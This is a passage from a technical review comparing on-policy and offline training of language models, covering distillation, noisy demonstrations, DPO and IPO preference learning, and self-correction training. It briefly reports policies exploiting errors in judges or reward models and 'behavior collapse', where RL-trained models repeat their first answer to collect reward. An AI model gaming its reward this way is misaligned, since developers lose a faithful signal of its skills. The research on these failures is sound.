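Both students are misspecified, but only the second has to give up height, which determines the reward, to match the teacher's horizontal position, which does not affect the reward. The example shows when imitation works, but it does not show that on-policy data helps. Forward and reverse KL are equal for normal distributions with the same spread, so SFT with enough demonstrations would produce the same two students.

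Real models can also differ greatly from their teachers without performing much worse. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, a very large reasoning model, with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Their accuracy differed by about 5.5 percentage points. The distributions of the two models' response lengths alone imply a total variation distance of at least about 30%, meaning that the probabilities they assign to some set of responses differ by at least about 30 percentage points.

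*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi et al., 2025) shows, according to Zhang and colleagues, that a specially designed offline method makes optimal use of data for getting close to the teacher in Hellinger distance, even under misspecification. Any statistical advantage of online data must then come from finding a student that earns a higher reward, and that student may not be the one most similar to the teacher.

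Zhang and colleagues also checked their condition on two real teachers of the same size. On-policy distillation from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy on AIME from 25.0% to 32.8%, while distillation from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised it only to 27.1%. The estimated bound on lost reward was lower for the better teacher, as the theory predicts. They calculated the bound from 162 saved versions of the student and the measured accuracy of each, so it helps explain the difference, but a developer could not have used it to choose a teacher in advance.

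### Copying a teacher trained from the same model

To test the realizable case, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with RL. They then trained the original model to imitate the RL-trained version, using either SFT or on-policy distillation. The student can represent this teacher exactly because the teacher is the same network with different weights.

They ran the experiment on three tasks with models of at most 3 billion parameters. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. DeepScaleR contains about 40,000 harder mathematics problems, and for this task they tested the models on two sets of competition problems, AIME and MATH.

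SFT matched the RL-trained teacher on all three tasks, and on-policy distillation was no more accurate and learned no faster. SFT fell well short of that teacher when the demonstrations came from a less similar source, which was reference solutions for Countdown and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for GSM8K. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solves more than 95% of GSM8K problems, so a lack of skill in that model cannot explain the shortfall on that task.

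Performance outside the training task followed the same pattern. On Countdown problems with larger numbers than those in training, SFT on the RL-trained teacher's outputs did about as well as the teacher, while SFT on the reference solutions did much worse. After training on GSM8K, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5 points when the training outputs came from the RL-trained teacher and by more than 2 points when they came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

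These results are strong evidence against the claim that imitation needs on-policy data to match RL. The student was trained to imitate a fixed set of texts written by another model, and it did as well as the model trained with RL. It also forgot little, so a model can retain its earlier abilities without training on its own outputs.

The results still allow for a weaker version of the claim, because the teacher's texts were probably similar to what the student would have written. The teacher started as the same model, and the RL training penalized it for drifting away. The successful and unsuccessful runs therefore differed both in whether the student could represent the teacher and in how unfamiliar the teacher's texts were to it. Separating these factors would take a teacher with the student's architecture but a very different way of writing. RL on the model's own outputs also had to produce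 the teacher first, so SFT transferred a skill that the teacher had already learned through on-policy training.

The unsuccessful runs also leave open whether on-policy distillation would have done better. Zhang and colleagues did not try it with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp or with the reference solutions, which have no model to give scores. Their experiments show that SFT does poorly with dissimilar demonstrations, but they rely on other work for the claim that on-policy distillation does better.

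### Demonstrations with occasional mistakes

Demonstrations can also fail a student who is perfectly able to represent a good policy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a demonstrator that follows a clean expert π* most of the time but takes an action from a noise distribution ν with probability η at each step:

π_η = (1 − η) π* + η ν

The student sees only the noisy version, and its goal is to match the clean one.

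Suppose each demonstration has 200 steps and each step has a 2% chance of noise. Only about 1.8% of demonstrations (0.98²⁰⁰), or one in 57, will then contain no noise. A slip can do more damage than a single wrong label, because the demonstrator continues from wherever the slip led, and the rest of the demonstration may be useless.

In the hardest case, two candidate policies are identical until the last step, and any earlier slip leads to a dead end where both behave the same way. Only the demonstrations that reach the last step without a slip help to distinguish the two. Even if the learner knows η and ν and corrects for them, the guarantee for cloning on the squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert is of order

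(1 + ηκ) (1 − η)^−(H+2) × log(|Π|/δ) / n

The number κ limits how much more probability the noise may put on an action than the candidate policies do, and it can be set to 1 if those policies are deterministic. Sriraman and colleagues also proved that in some tasks every offline learner needs at least on the order of ηκ / ((1 − η)^(H+1) × d) demonstrations to bring this distance down to d, so no offline method can avoid exponential growth in these tasks. The exponent H + 1 is nearly the same as the H + 2 in the guarantee. At 2% noise, the exponential factor in the guarantee is about 59 for 200 steps and more than 10¹⁷ for 2,000 steps.

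Online learning avoids this because the student's actions determine the next state. The noisy expert labels each state the student reaches, and about 2% of the labels may be wrong, but a wrong label does not affect which state the student reaches next. The corresponding factor is (1 + ηκ)/(1 − η)², which is about 1.06 at any length for κ = 1 and 2% noise. It multiplies the mismatch between the noisy expert and an equally noisy copy of the student, measured in the student's states.

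Sriraman and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, NAIL, that needs at most on the order of H² rounds when the noise is known, even without a limit on κ. They showed that for some tasks the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to H. If the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is moderate and spread over many actions, a related algorithm works without knowing the noise, and the number of rounds it needs does not grow with H.

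This is the clearest theoretical case for on-policy data, because the offline and online learners both receive actions sampled from the same noisy expert. They differ in who chooses the actions that lead from one state to the next.

### On-policy data can also be too noisy

Sriraman and colleagues tested the theory on a one-layer transformer that adds 31 numbers modulo 7, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The model writes the running total after each number. In the noisy version, the teacher had a 0.2 probability of replacing each total with a random digit. After the first wrong total, everything else it wrote was random. Only about 0.3% of the demonstrations were fully correct.

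With clean demonstrations, SFT learned faster than any of the online methods. When the demonstrations were noisy, SFT learned nothing, and standard on-policy distillation also failed to learn, even after more than a million teacher queries. A variant based on NAIL reached perfect accuracy.

Standard distillation samples each token of the prefix according to the student's probabilities, so the student sometimes writes an unlikely, wrong total. In this task, the teacher's feedback is random after any such mistake, whoever made it. The variant instead uses *greedy decoding*, which takes the student's most likely token at every step. This avoids many of these mistakes and keeps the feedback useful. The student therefore had to stay in states where the teacher could help, and writing its own data was not enough to ensure this.

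The noise in this task is deliberately severe, since a real teacher can often continue sensibly after a small error. In some milder combinations of noise and length, SFT worked better with slightly noisy demonstrations than with clean ones. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the noise exposed the student to unusual states, much as random words did in the image-captioning experiment with scheduled sampling.

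Their second test used GSM8K, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the teacher and a 270-million-parameter one as the student. They controlled the noise through the temperature, which makes sampling more random as it rises. At temperature 1 the teacher solved 59.9% of the test problems. At temperature 4 it solved none, and its text often degenerated into random characters.

The student solved 9.1% of the problems before training. With the temperature-1 teacher, all the online methods did much better than SFT, and the best reached about 40%. With the temperature-4 teacher, SFT and standard on-policy distillation both ended at zero, while training on greedy prefixes raised the student's accuracy above 9.1%. A teacher whose complete solutions are always wrong can still provide useful information about the next token when the prefix is sensible. But the temperature-4 condition is far from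 normal practice, and Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge that the gain at temperature 1 may come from the difference in size between the models.

### What happens when teacher and student share an architecture

The two 2026 papers disagree about whether on-policy distillation beats SFT when an RL-trained teacher has the same architecture as its student. Sriraman and colleagues state that it does and offer noise as the explanation. They cite Agarwal and colleagues and Thinking Machines for this, but do not test it themselves with an RL-trained teacher. Zhang and colleagues test it and find no advantage.

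| Test | Teacher and student | Noise in the teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, three tasks | Same model before and after RL | Ordinary sampling | SFT matched the teacher, and distillation added nothing |
| Sriraman and colleagues, modular addition | Same small transformer design | None | SFT learned fastest |
| Sriraman and colleagues, modular addition | Same small transformer design | 20% per token until the first error, then random | Only the greedy variant learned |
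| Sriraman and colleagues, GSM8K | 1 billion and 270 million parameters | Temperature 1 | Distillation beat SFT |

In both papers, SFT did at least as well as on-policy distillation when the teacher shared the student's architecture and had no added noise, so the measured results do not conflict. The disagreement is about whether the ordinary randomness of an RL-trained teacher is enough to make SFT worse.

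The Countdown experiment suggests that SFT can match a teacher even when the demonstrations contain slips, at least on short problems. Zhang and colleagues sampled the demonstrations at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely tokens, so the texts contained whatever slips the teacher normally makes. SFT still matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation did not surpass the teacher, as it might have if it had recovered a cleaner policy from the noisy one. Slips may do little harm in such solutions because a reasoning model can notice and correct them, whereas the exponential lower bound depends on slips that make the rest of a demonstration useless. A more decisive test would keep the architecture fixed and gradually raise the teacher's temperature on problems with much longer solutions.

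### Continuous actions

A student can match a text token exactly, but a robot's actions are often real numbers, such as the force at a joint, and an imitator will almost always be slightly off. The Hellinger distance between two deterministic policies is at its maximum even if their forces differ only slightly, so Foster and colleagues' bound gives no useful guarantee for such policies.

Small errors can then grow exponentially. Suppose a robot's deviation from its path grows by 5% per step unless the robot corrects it, and the demonstrations stay too close to the path to show the correction. A deviation of a thousandth of a millimeter becomes about 17 millimeters after 200 steps, because 1.05²⁰⁰ is about 17,000. This does not happen in every system. The simulated walking robot of Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, and its performance relative to the expert did not worsen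 over longer horizons.

Researchers may also blame compounding errors for problems with other causes. Many robot policies predict a sequence of actions and carry out several of them before using a new camera image. A common explanation for why this helps is that making fewer decisions gives errors fewer chances to compound. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation against one based on memory. Human demonstrators remember what they have just done, but the typical robot policy sees only the last one or two camera frames, so it cannot reproduce decisions that depend on memory.

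In four simulated tasks, replacing demonstrators that used memory with ones that relied only on the current state largely removed the advantage of acting without new observations. The best policies then made a new observation after every action. On a furniture-assembly task, trying to reduce compounding error directly, with a version of DAgger in which the expert takes over when needed, had a much smaller effect than changing the demonstrator. Giving the policy a long enough memory also removed the advantage of acting without new observations.

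Zeng and colleagues conclude that compounding errors matter, but less than missing memory in their setting. Their experiments address why robots benefit from acting without looking, a narrower question than why offline imitation falls short. They still show that a student can fail over many steps because it lacks information its teacher used, and collecting data in the student's own states does not supply that information.

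## Preference learning with the same loss and a different source of responses

Preference learning can test the effect of the data source more directly than imitation can. Its loss function compares a preferred response with a rejected one, whoever wrote them, so an experimenter can replace another model's responses with the student's own without changing the loss function.

### How DPO and IPO work

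The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. The developer first trains a reward model, which gives each response a score r, to predict which response people prefer. RL then maximizes that score, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy π₀. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

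σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Under this assumption, people choose a response that scores one point higher 73% of the time.

DPO merges the two stages. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best policy in the second stage, π₀ reweighted by reward, and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The term with Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The policy's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward model. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, define

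h = log [ π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x) ] − log [ π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x) ]

This measures how far training has shifted the odds toward the preferred response. The loss for one pair is f(βh), where

DPO: f(z) = log(1 + e^(−z))

IPO: f(z) = (z − ½)²

The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, whereas the identity preference optimization (IPO) loss is lowest at h = 1/(2β) and rises beyond it. When β is 0.1, the IPO target is h = 5, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by about 148.

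Both losses depend only on h, the difference between the two responses. Suppose the starting policy gives 2% to a correct solution of 4 + 3 × 5 and 2% to a wrong one. If training lowers the correct solution to 1% and the wrong one to 0.1%, then h is 2.3 and both losses improve, even though the correct solution is less likely. The other 2.9% of probability moves to responses outside the pair, and neither loss depends on what those responses are.

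In the online version of either method, the current policy writes both responses and a judge marks the better one.

### A comparison at equal distance from the starting model

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) used IPO to compare the two on four datasets of human comparisons. One contained summaries, two contained conversations that tested helpfulness and harmlessness, and the fourth came from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between chatbots.

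An 11-billion-parameter "golden" judge, trained on the human comparisons, relabeled every dataset, and its labels replaced human judgments as the ground truth. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on the relabeled pairs. In the online runs, a second judge, the same size as the policy, trained on those pairs and then compared new responses from the current policy. All the preference information in both kinds of run therefore came from the same relabeled pairs.

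Too much training of either kind makes responses worse, because the policy starts to exploit errors in the judge or quirks of the dataset. Tang and colleagues therefore compared policies at equal KL(π ‖ π₀), the same distance from the starting model. They scored each policy by how often the golden judge preferred its responses to those of a fixed, strong baseline.

Online training generally did better at a given distance, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two. The offline runs had the advantage of a search over learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while the online runs used one setting. Online training also used more computation, and the comparison did not adjust for this.

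### Shuffling the online data

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better simply because it covers a wider range of responses. They recorded every pair and verdict from an online run and used the recording as a fixed dataset. Training on it in the original order reproduces the online run, because the starting weights and every batch are the same. This training is offline, but every pair is on-policy when the student trains on it. The online advantage therefore does not require collecting data during training, as long as the pairs match the policy at each step.

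They then shuffled the recording, so the student trained on the same responses with the same verdicts, but many pairs came from a much earlier or later version of the policy. Performance was little better than with the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training. Because the verdicts were identical, the accuracy of the online judge cannot explain the difference. Performance fell only when the order changed substantially.

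Better responses did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues generated pairs with the final online policy after 4,000 training steps and labeled them with the golden judge. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. In theory, IPO should produce a policy better than the one that generated the data, but the proof assumes that the data source gives some probability to every possible response.

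Two more datasets helped separate the quality of the responses from their similarity to the student. The results with IPO were as follows.

| Who wrote the pairs | Result |
|---|---|
| The current policy | Best overall |
| The online policy, lightly shuffled | About the same as online |
| The online policy, fully shuffled | Little better than the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The original dataset | Below online |
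| The starting policy and the policy after 800 steps | Similar to the original dataset, varying by task |
| The policies after 800 and 4,000 steps | Worse than pairs that included the starting policy |
| The policy after 4,000 steps, both responses | Barely better than the starting model |

Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy or something close to it. A larger difference in quality within each pair did not help if neither response came from such a source. The original dataset was close to the starting policy because that policy had first been fine-tuned on both responses of every pair. The offline runs therefore began with nearly on-policy data, and the main comparison measures what happens as the student moves away from that data.

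### Better judges of pairs did not write better responses

A policy trained with IPO or DPO can also classify pairs of responses, since the sign of h predicts which one is better. On the original dataset, policies trained offline reached about 60% to 70% accuracy. Policies trained online stayed slightly below 50%, no better than guessing, but wrote better responses. Among the offline runs alone, accuracy was almost unrelated to response quality.

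The probability of the preferred responses in the dataset fell in every run, and most in the offline runs. The same thing happens in the arithmetic example, where a policy widens the difference between two responses by making both less likely. In online training, the policy currently tends to write both responses, so shifting probability between them changes what it writes next.

Tang and colleagues also ran SFT on the better response of each pair, so the loss no longer pushed down the rejected responses. Online training still outperformed offline training on the original pairs, except on Chatbot Arena, but the shuffled recording did about as well as online training. The failure of shuffled data therefore depends on the loss. Pairs from the wrong stage of training may do the most harm when the loss lowers the probability of responses the student no longer writes, because the freed probability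 can move to any other response.

Tang and colleagues repeated the experiments with larger policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, the gap between online training and training on shuffled data shrank considerably. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank more slowly. The experiments support using on-policy data for small models trained with IPO, but much less clearly for SFT on preferred responses or for larger models.

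### Why the model's own samples should add nothing

The online advantage is puzzling because the judge in the online runs was trained on the same comparisons as the offline policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that training a reward model can only lose information about the original preferences, and that sampling from the policy cannot add any. The puzzle does not arise when a person or a program checks each new answer, because each verdict adds new information.

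Swamy and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the detour through a reward model makes no difference. Suppose every available reward model has the form r(y) = log π(y) for some available policy, and every available policy corresponds to such a reward model. The argument then has three steps:

1. Fitting a reward model to the comparisons selects the one that makes them most likely, r̂ = log π̂. Fitting a policy directly selects the same π̂.
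2. RL on r̂, with a bonus for keeping the policy random, has a best policy proportional to exp(r̂(y)).
3. Since exp(log π̂(y)) is just π̂(y), RL returns the policy that direct fitting had already found.

The result holds regardless of how few comparisons there are or how poorly they cover the possible responses. This version leaves out the starting policy π₀. A version that includes π₀ also requires the available policies to contain the ideal solutions.

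They proved a similar result for a method that treats each demonstration as the preferred response and the student's own output as the rejected one. With a linear loss, the student's outputs contribute nothing to the expected update:

Σ_y π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The first equality holds because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. This leaves ordinary SFT. So training against the student's own outputs has no effect on average in this setting, unless a verdict distinguishes good outputs from bad ones.

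If online training does help, at least one of these ideal conditions must fail. The main explanations differ in which condition they reject.

### Own samples reveal where the policy has drifted

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference between offline methods and RLHF to coverage. Offline methods control the policy only on responses in the dataset, while RLHF averages its drift penalty over responses the policy generates.

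Suppose there are three possible responses, and the starting policy gives them probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%. People like the first two equally, so the best policy leaves these probabilities unchanged. A policy that gives 45%, 45% and 10% has the same DPO loss, because the odds between the first two are the same. Yet its KL(π ‖ π₀) is infinite, because it sometimes produces the third response, which the starting policy never does. With β at 0.1, the implied reward for each of the first two responses is off by only about 0.01, so even an almost exact fit to the data does not prevent this.

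To limit the damage, Song and colleagues bound how much more probability a policy can give a response than the starting policy does. Write ε for the average squared error of the learned reward on the starting policy's responses. The loss in performance is then at most of order

C_all √ε for DPO

C_near √ε for RLHF

where C_all is the largest value of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over all policies, and C_near is the largest over policies within a fixed KL distance of the start. The second number is never larger than the first and can be much smaller. This is the same kind of ratio as in the coverage bound for imitation, but with the starting model in place of the teacher.

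The RLHF guarantee requires the reward model's scores to be bounded. If the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score, RLHF would fail in the same way. The guarantee can also be weak in practice. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL distance can reach 20, and a policy within that distance can still give some responses vastly more probability than the starting policy does.

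Song and colleagues tested the idea with HyPO, which applies DPO to fixed pairs and uses the student's own ungraded samples only to estimate the drift penalty. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL distance to the starting model from 69 to 49. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, a standard RL algorithm, so controlling drift did not recover the whole advantage of online training.

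On this explanation, the data source does matter, but fresh samples would add little if a fixed dataset already covered the responses to which the student might drift. According to Tang and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues similarly found that online methods had no clear advantage when the highest-reward responses already lay within the range of the offline data. Tajwar and colleagues still preferred to combine on-policy sampling with a loss that contrasts good and bad responses, because the two had separate benefits.

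In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed an example in which DPO selects a response that RLHF would never produce. Song and colleagues object that this example relies on arbitrarily large errors in DPO's implied reward, and they construct another in which DPO fails even when those errors are tiny.

### Limits of the reward model and the policy

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens with unlimited data when the reward model cannot represent the true reward, the policy cannot represent the ideal behavior, or both.

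| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the ideal | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO reaches it, but RLHF may not |
| Policy cannot | RLHF finds the best available policy, but DPO may not | Either can win |

When the policy is too weak but the reward model is not, online DPO cannot always match RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it closer to the RLHF objective. In a small experiment with GPT-2 Large, Shi and colleagues used a perfect reward model and froze the first half of the policy's layers, and RLHF outperformed online DPO as expected. Both methods train on the current policy's responses, so the data source cannot explain the difference. With a weakened reward model and a fully trainable policy, online DPO outperformed RLHF.

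On-policy data can improve the final policy when the policy and the reward model are both too weak in equivalent ways. RLHF and offline DPO then produce equally good policies, but online DPO produces a better one in some tasks. A policy that cannot fit every preference has to compromise, and online sampling focuses its accuracy on the responses it currently writes. The on-policy data causes the improvement in this case, whereas with a weak policy and a good reward model, on-policy data is a by-product of using RLHF.

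The reward model has another advantage when data is limited. It scores a complete line, such as "4 + 3 = 7, and 7 × 5 = 35", whereas a policy has to choose the first token before the rest is written. The policy must therefore learn how likely each possible opening is to lead to a good answer. That likelihood depends on both the reward and what the starting model tends to write, and it can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

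Shi and colleagues analyzed a two-token task in which only k of d features affect the reward for the first token. With n comparisons, reward learning can reduce its squared error to the order of k log(d)/n, while DPO's error remains at least of order d/n once n is large. For k = 10 and d = 1,000, these rates are about 69/n and 1,000/n, before constants. Reward learning must be designed to look for a small set of relevant features to achieve the lower error, and the proof covers only two tokens.

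### Checking may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favor a related explanation, that for many problems it is easier to recognize a good answer than to produce one. A reward model can therefore learn a simple rule from limited comparisons, and RL then searches for a policy that does well under that rule. Fitting a policy directly must search all policies, including many that would not do well under any simple rule.

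On this view, on-policy data is mostly a by-product. The policy has to generate samples so that RL can find the best policy for the reward model, but the advantage comes from the rule the reward model learned. In experiments on summarization with Pythia models, Swamy and colleagues used the DPO optimizer for both online and offline training so that the choice of optimizer would not affect the comparison. They found evidence that neither better control of drift nor a computational benefit from on-policy sampling fully explained the advantage, though they could not rule out a contribution from either.

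The DeepMind experiments support part of this explanation. The 770-million-parameter judge was more accurate than a policy of the same size used as a classifier, as expected if judging is easier. But the shuffled recording contained that judge's judgments of a wide range of responses, and small policies trained on it with IPO still fell short, so an easily learned reward can't fully explain those results. It better explains the runs that used SFT on preferred responses, because in those runs the shuffled recording did about as well as online training.

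### How recent the student's responses need to be

Later work suggests that preference learning still works well when the responses are somewhat out of date. When Lanchantin and colleagues varied the delay between weight updates, semi-online and fully online DPO performed similarly, and both clearly outperformed offline DPO. This held for mathematics with checkable answers and for open-ended instructions scored by a reward model. The result agrees with the finding that light shuffling does no harm. A developer can therefore have the student write a large batch of responses and train on it for a while before collecting more. Stale rollouts are also a problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

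### When another model's pairs work better

A student's own responses help less when it rarely writes a good one. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three models with DPO on either pairs of their own responses or pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The same judge labeled both kinds of pair. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended instructions.

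| Model | Before training | After UltraFeedback pairs | After its own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama gained three times as much from its own pairs as from public ones, while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from public pairs. After a first round of training on public pairs, however, Zephyr gained more from its own pairs, which raised its score from 20.8 to 33.3, than from more public pairs, which raised it only to 23.8. After a first round on its own pairs, it still gained more from public ones. Phi-2's scores changed too little to support much of a conclusion.

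Sun and colleagues propose that diverse responses matter most early in training and high-quality responses matter most later. Coverage gives a similar explanation. If the student writes two poor responses, a judge can only pick the less poor one, while public pairs can include a better response. Once the student writes reasonable responses, comparing them addresses the mistakes it still makes. The two-stage account would be circular if the only way to identify the stage were to see which data worked, so Sun and colleagues also developed a method to estimate the stage directly.

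### Pairs from another model in several languages

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained the model EuroLLM-9B on preferences in seven European languages. The model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. Each preference pair consisted of the best response and one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. They then repeated the experiment with responses from a smaller model, aya-3B.

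EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own preference pairs and in 8 when trained on aya-3B's. Each setting combined one test language with training on either that language or all seven, and the structured tests mainly covered knowledge and language understanding. The largest gain was 3.6 points with its own pairs, in Italian, and 1.7 points with aya-3B's. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that the gains require on-policy data, but the difference is small. Excluding Italian, the average gain from training on one language was the same for both sources, about 0.2 points.

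The same experiments included SFT on only the best response to each prompt. These are the changes from the original EuroLLM-9B, in points averaged across the seven languages.

| Training | Own responses | Responses from aya-3B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best response, one language | −0.8 | −4.7 |
| SFT on the best response, all languages | 0.0 | −6.8 |
| DPO on pairs, one language | +0.7 | +0.1 |
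| DPO on pairs, all languages | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Changing the source of the responses shifted results by roughly 4 to 7 points for SFT but less than 1 point for DPO. One likely reason is that SFT makes the student copy everything about the smaller model's text, including its weaknesses, while DPO uses only the difference between two responses. However, the SFT runs also used a learning rate 40 times higher, which could have increased the damage from unfamiliar text. Aya-3B is also the weaker model, so the comparison changed the quality of the responses as well as their source.

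In a test on Danish alone, offline DPO on the original model's responses gained about 0.6 points, while fully online DPO did not help, staying within 0.2 points of the original model. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott suggest that the online policy learned to exploit errors in the reward model. The online run also used 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, so its best responses were probably worse.

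## Teaching a model to correct its own mistakes

In preference learning, a developer can choose whose responses the student compares, but a model that revises its own answers in use always has to find its own mistakes. Self-correction therefore tests the on-policy explanation directly. Suppose a developer trains the student to fix the arithmetic of another model, which gets the order of operations right but often makes mistakes in the final addition. The student may become good at rechecking additions and still overlook its own mistake when it works out 4 + 3 × 5 as "4 + 3 = 7, and 7 × 5 = 35". If the source of the data explains everything, training on the student's current mistakes should succeed, and training on mistakes from another source should help much less.

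### Two attempts at each problem

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on two Gemini models, now several generations old. The model solves a problem, is then told to correct any error in its solution, and writes a second solution. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model has to judge for itself whether it made a mistake. During training, a program checks the answers and supplies the reward, but the model gets no feedback from it when in use.

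For mathematics they used Gemini 1.5 Flash and 500 test problems from MATH. Without special training, asking for a second attempt did harm. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, mostly because the model replaced right answers with wrong ones. They then compared three ways to train the skill:

- STaR is filtered sampling applied to pairs of attempts. It keeps only the pairs in which a wrong answer becomes a right one. They ran three rounds of this.
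- Pair-SFT takes wrong answers from the original model, matches each with a correct answer to the same problem, and runs SFT on the pairs as if the second answer were a revision of the first.
- SCoRe, their own method, uses RL on attempts that the current model writes during training.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
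| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all the problems. The STaR result depends on extra training pairs in which both attempts are correct. Without them the change was −14.2 points, because the model kept changing right answers to wrong ones. When such pairs were added to Pair-SFT, the model never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one, so the change was zero.

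Most of SCoRe's improvement over the untrained model comes from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where this happened fell by 14.4 points, while the share where a wrong answer was corrected rose by only 1.2. SCoRe had fewer wrong first answers to correct, though, and it fixed 14.5% of them, compared with 9.5% for the untrained model. Its advantage over Pair-SFT in the "Change" column is 13 problems out of 500. These numbers alone would make only a modest case for on-policy training.

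### Repairing another model's programs

The results for programming are more striking. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, and tested it in two ways. In the first test, MBPP-R, the model had to repair faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. In the second, it made two attempts of its own at each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, another programming test.

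| Training | Repairs of PaLM 2's programs | HumanEval, first attempt | HumanEval, second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% | −1.8 |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% | +12.2 |

Pair-SFT was almost as good as SCoRe at fixing PaLM 2's programs on MBPP-R, but it made the model worse at revising its own programs on HumanEval. The on-policy explanation predicts this, but the two tests also differ in other ways. Unlike HumanEval, MBPP-R draws on the same collection of exercises as the training data. Every program in MBPP-R is also faulty, so the model never has to decide whether a program needs changing. On HumanEval it does, and after Pair-SFT it fixed 4.3% of the programs and broke 6.1%.

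In another measurement on MATH, Kumar and colleagues removed the difference in problems by testing corrections of two kinds of first attempt on the same held-out problems. They repeatedly tested the model during Pair-SFT, giving it a fixed set of attempts that the original model had written before training and new attempts that it wrote itself at each test. Its corrections of the fixed attempts improved slightly, while its corrections of its own attempts got substantially worse.

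As a model improves, its remaining mistakes may be harder to correct, but Pair-SFT hardly changed first-attempt accuracy, so this is unlikely to explain much. The fixed attempts also came from an earlier version of the same model. As with the shuffled recordings in preference learning, data the student had generated became less useful once the student had changed.

### On-policy training that failed too

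Kumar and colleagues tried to fix this with ordinary on-policy RL, having the current model write both attempts during training and rewarding it for a correct second answer. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the difference between them did not grow, and the model soon gave the same answer twice on most problems.

A model can earn the full reward on the training problems in two ways. It can learn to find and fix mistakes, or it can learn to answer correctly the first time and then repeat itself. The second strategy needs no new skill, and learning it instead of self-correction is called *behavior collapse*. Models trained with STaR and Pair-SFT showed a similar tendency, often making few or no edits to the first answer.

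The RL run used data from the current model throughout, so a mismatch between training mistakes and real mistakes cannot explain the failure. Kumar and colleagues conclude that on-policy data removes the mismatch but does not prevent the collapse. This counts against the strong form of the claim, because training on on-policy data still failed to teach self-correction until they changed the reward.

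SCoRe makes that change in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward for a correct second attempt, while a strong KL penalty keeps its first attempts close to the original model's. It can no longer raise its reward by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to improve on a poor one.
2. The model earns a reward for both attempts, with a bonus for progress between them. With r₁ and r₂ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), and they set α to 10.

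| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −10 |

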